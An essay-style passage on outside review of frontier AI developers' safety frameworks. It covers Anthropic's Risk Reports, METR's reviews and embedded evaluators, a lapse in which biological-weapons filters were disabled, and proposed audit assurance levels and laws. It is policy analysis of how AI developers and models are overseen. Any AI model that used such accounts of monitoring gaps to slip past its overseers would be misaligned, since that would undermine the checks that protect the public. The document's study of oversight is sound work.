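The paper lists a stricter consequence for failing a review, in which the developer holds back certain work until it complies in every area. None of the paper's packages includes this option. It would be excessive if the only failure were a late document, but it is harder to see why a developer should carry on as normal after a failed review, as it would under the minimalist package.

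### Turning a promise into a control

Some promises in a framework are easier for outsiders to check than others. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into controls and then checking each one. Anthropic's promise to share every final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees is well suited to this method. Risk Reports assess the dangers of the company's models, and Anthropic promises to publish them every three to six months. The employees can compare the full report with the public version and object if the company has redacted too much.

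A control based on this promise might read: "Within five working days of approving a Risk Report, the company gives at least 200 current employees access to the complete text." The reviewer could test it in three steps:

1. Compare the file that employees can open with the version that the chief executive approved.
2. Take the system's list of people with access on the fifth day, and remove contractors, duplicates and anyone who has left.
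3. Count the remaining names.

If 199 names remain, the control has failed, and any competent reviewer should reach the same conclusion. But the five-day deadline is invented. Anthropic's policy doesn't set one, so the reviewer and the company would have to agree on it, as an accountant and a client do when they define a vague NIST outcome. They would also have to decide whether giving 200 people access to a folder counts as sharing it if nobody tells those people about it.

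Counting the staff who receive the unredacted report doesn't show whether the promise works, either. The company would pass even if all 200 worked in sales, where few people could tell whether a missing paragraph about a biology test mattered. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all its regular-clearance staff. It narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

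Other promises in the policy leave different amounts to judgement.

| Anthropic's promise | What a reviewer could check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication | The two dates | Whether something important happened in between |
| Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust | Time stamps on the files | Very little |
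| The company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days | The written request | Whether 30 days is long enough |
| A "significantly redacted" report on a "highly capable" model gets an outside review | Whether someone recorded a decision on both points | Whether the missing information would matter to a reasonable safety researcher |

The last promise matters most and is the hardest to test. A reviewer can confirm that executives discussed the redactions, but has to form an independent opinion to judge whether they made the right decision.

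### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Anthropic has published some of its own failures. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four from the policy's first year:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced some provisional tests of how well models work on their own, without first updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
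- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers.
- It hadn't designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The late evaluations are the easiest for a compliance reviewer to find and probably the least important. The missing testing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is.

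The company responded partly by relaxing its rules to allow six months between evaluations, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. This is a sensible reason, since it is better to do a test carefully and finish three days late than to do it poorly on time. But if the payroll company missed its one-day deadline for closing leavers' accounts and then gave itself two days, the hospital would want somebody else to judge whether two days was safe.

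In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors help train and test models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

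Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything that people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. It raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

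A minimalist compliance review would almost certainly have missed the gap, because organisation charts don't show which filters are running. A more thorough reviewer could also have missed it by working from the list of risks in February's report, which left out the feedback platforms. To find it, someone would have needed to list every way to reach the models and send a forbidden question through each one.

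### Anthropic's rules for outside review

By 2025, Anthropic had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. Version 3.4 of its safety framework requires a review about once a year. The review covers the framework's "main procedural commitments" but doesn't assess whether they produce good outcomes, and Anthropic isn't required to publish the result.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced a separate outside review of Risk Reports, which is closer to an adequacy review. Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how the company could reduce the risks. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic calls the review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

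The policy makes this review compulsory only if two conditions hold. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model. Anthropic applies this label if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Second, the report must be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any of four parties within Anthropic's own governance can decide that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of the policy.

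Requiring outside review only for heavily redacted reports makes sense, since outsiders can assess a nearly complete report for themselves. But limiting the requirement to models that could replace the whole research staff allows Anthropic to publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without any outside review. It also means that the duty begins when mistakes are already very harmful.

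Since April 2026 the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report, though the review can be private. The trust must also approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not yet requested a review.

Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic, though they can be friends with employees.

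Together, the reviewers see every section of the report, and Anthropic removes only what it must to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. The policy guarantees them only the report and some answers to follow-up questions, not access to the systems the report describes. Their reviews also come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, it then goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers may receive it up to a week later. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

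### What METR's reviews found

Most of the published reviews come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. For its first pilot with Anthropic, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In spring 2026 it examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through such automation. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

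METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey of 16 employees in which the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they meant. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

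Anthropic had written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and in May it published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took the expected corrections into account (METR, 2026). METR accepted the overall conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone.

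An outsider found a factual error and several weaknesses that Anthropic's own process had missed. But the review was limited. It took about seven weeks from the first documents to the final drafts, did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview, and left out the report's sections on biological and chemical weapons. It could not have revealed the missing filters on the feedback platforms. Anthropic could also veto publication during this pilot, though it did not use the veto or remove anything.

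METR's access has since grown. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

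The first assessment under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know whether the findings rest on evidence they cannot see. They have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

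Anthropic has also tried a much weaker kind of review. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assessment by Claude, which had access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that Claude took 24 minutes, acknowledged its conflict of interest and criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' behaviour. The criticism was useful, but the review is still a self-assessment because Claude is part of what the report assesses.

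### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the White House commitments

Other developers have allowed some outside review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

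These assessments examined risk and behaviour, not whether a company keeps all the promises in its framework. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues named only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as having committed to compliance reviews. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls. Google DeepMind has a safety council that could receive a reviewer's findings, but it can't provide independent assurance because it is internal. In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, which may make the developers' practices more alike.

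Reviewers who examine several companies can check the parts of a framework that depend on competitors. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. A reviewer who sees only Anthropic's files can't tell whether either condition is true.

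Outsiders can verify little from public information about whether developers have kept their earlier promises to the White House. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

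The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without saying so. Some developers now publish more. For example, Anthropic lists tests by METR and by the British and US governments' AI institutes in its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. But with disclosure alone, the public would still have to rely on a company's own claims about its security.

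### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a review know how much the reviewer took on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

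| Level | What it involves | Feasible in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the proposed starting point for all frontier AI | Yes |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks; the near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Yes, as a goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet |
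| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Below the top of Brundage and colleagues' levels, a company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed. For example, METR's spring review found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations. To rule out such pressure, an auditor would need the original messages and a way to know that none were missing. METR's later access inside the company should make this kind of check easier, though the levels also depend on how much of the organisation an audit covers.

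The levels are broader than the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true, unlike a certificate that stays valid for three years. If an auditor tested a filter on one model, for example, the finding would lapse when the developer replaced that model.

They acknowledge that the levels in their proposal that would protect the public from a dishonest developer don't exist yet, so for now even the best audit depends partly on the developer's good faith. They recommend funding research and pilot audits to make the top two levels possible.

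### Objections to outside review

The developers' most serious concern is that a review could leak their secrets. A reviewer may learn how a company trains its models or protects their weights, which could help a competitor or a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. The count covers all kinds of suppliers and partners, so it is weak evidence about reviewers in particular. Companies can reduce the risk with supervised reading rooms, limited access for each reviewer and a log of every file opened. Anthropic already lets outside auditors assess its security for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which suggests that the problem is manageable.

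Secrecy also limits what the public can learn, and the reply is weaker on this point. Reviewers can see confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do, but METR's November assessment shows how little the published part can contain. A second reviewer with the same access could check the first one's reasoning without revealing the evidence to anyone else.

Reviews also cost money and take time from managers, lawyers and researchers. Some of this burden is the same for a company of any size, so it weighs more on small developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest starting with a narrower review and appointing one person to handle requests. However, a narrow review is cheaper partly because it finds less. For the largest developers, whose frameworks concern possible catastrophes, cost is a poor reason to stop at a minimalist review.

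Qualified and independent reviewers are scarce. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

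METR's reviews are some evidence that it can be critical. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and identified a misleading statement while the company still had a veto. But METR also agreed that the risk was very low, so the review didn't test what would happen if METR wanted to tell the public that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that independence depends heavily on who appoints and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, new ways of paying for audits, and a government-backed body that could discipline auditors.

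Finally, a favourable review can falsely reassure people. They may read "METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report" as approval of the whole report, when METR had examined only one section. A compliance review could mislead even more, because readers may take "the company follows its safety framework" to mean "the company is safe". Reviewers can reduce this risk by stating, next to their conclusion, which sections and systems they didn't examine, as METR did in a footnote about biological and chemical weapons. Reviews are still better than leaving the public with only the developer's own assessment, provided readers understand how little some reviews cover.

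### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their approach to using outside assessors and, when they release a new frontier model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer that made little use of outsiders could say so and still comply.

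SB 53 addresses the problem that developers can rewrite their own frameworks. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can be fined for false statements about following the framework. But Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily a breach of the law. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach based on published frameworks and incident reports.

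Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the models that could pose the most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The shortage of evaluators can therefore exempt a developer from outside testing. Even when independent evaluators do test a model, their results don't establish whether the developer follows the rest of its framework.

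*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes US legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate and has an interest in its details. A legal right of access would still meet one of Gyges's main objections, because a developer could no longer send evaluators away after an unwelcome finding.
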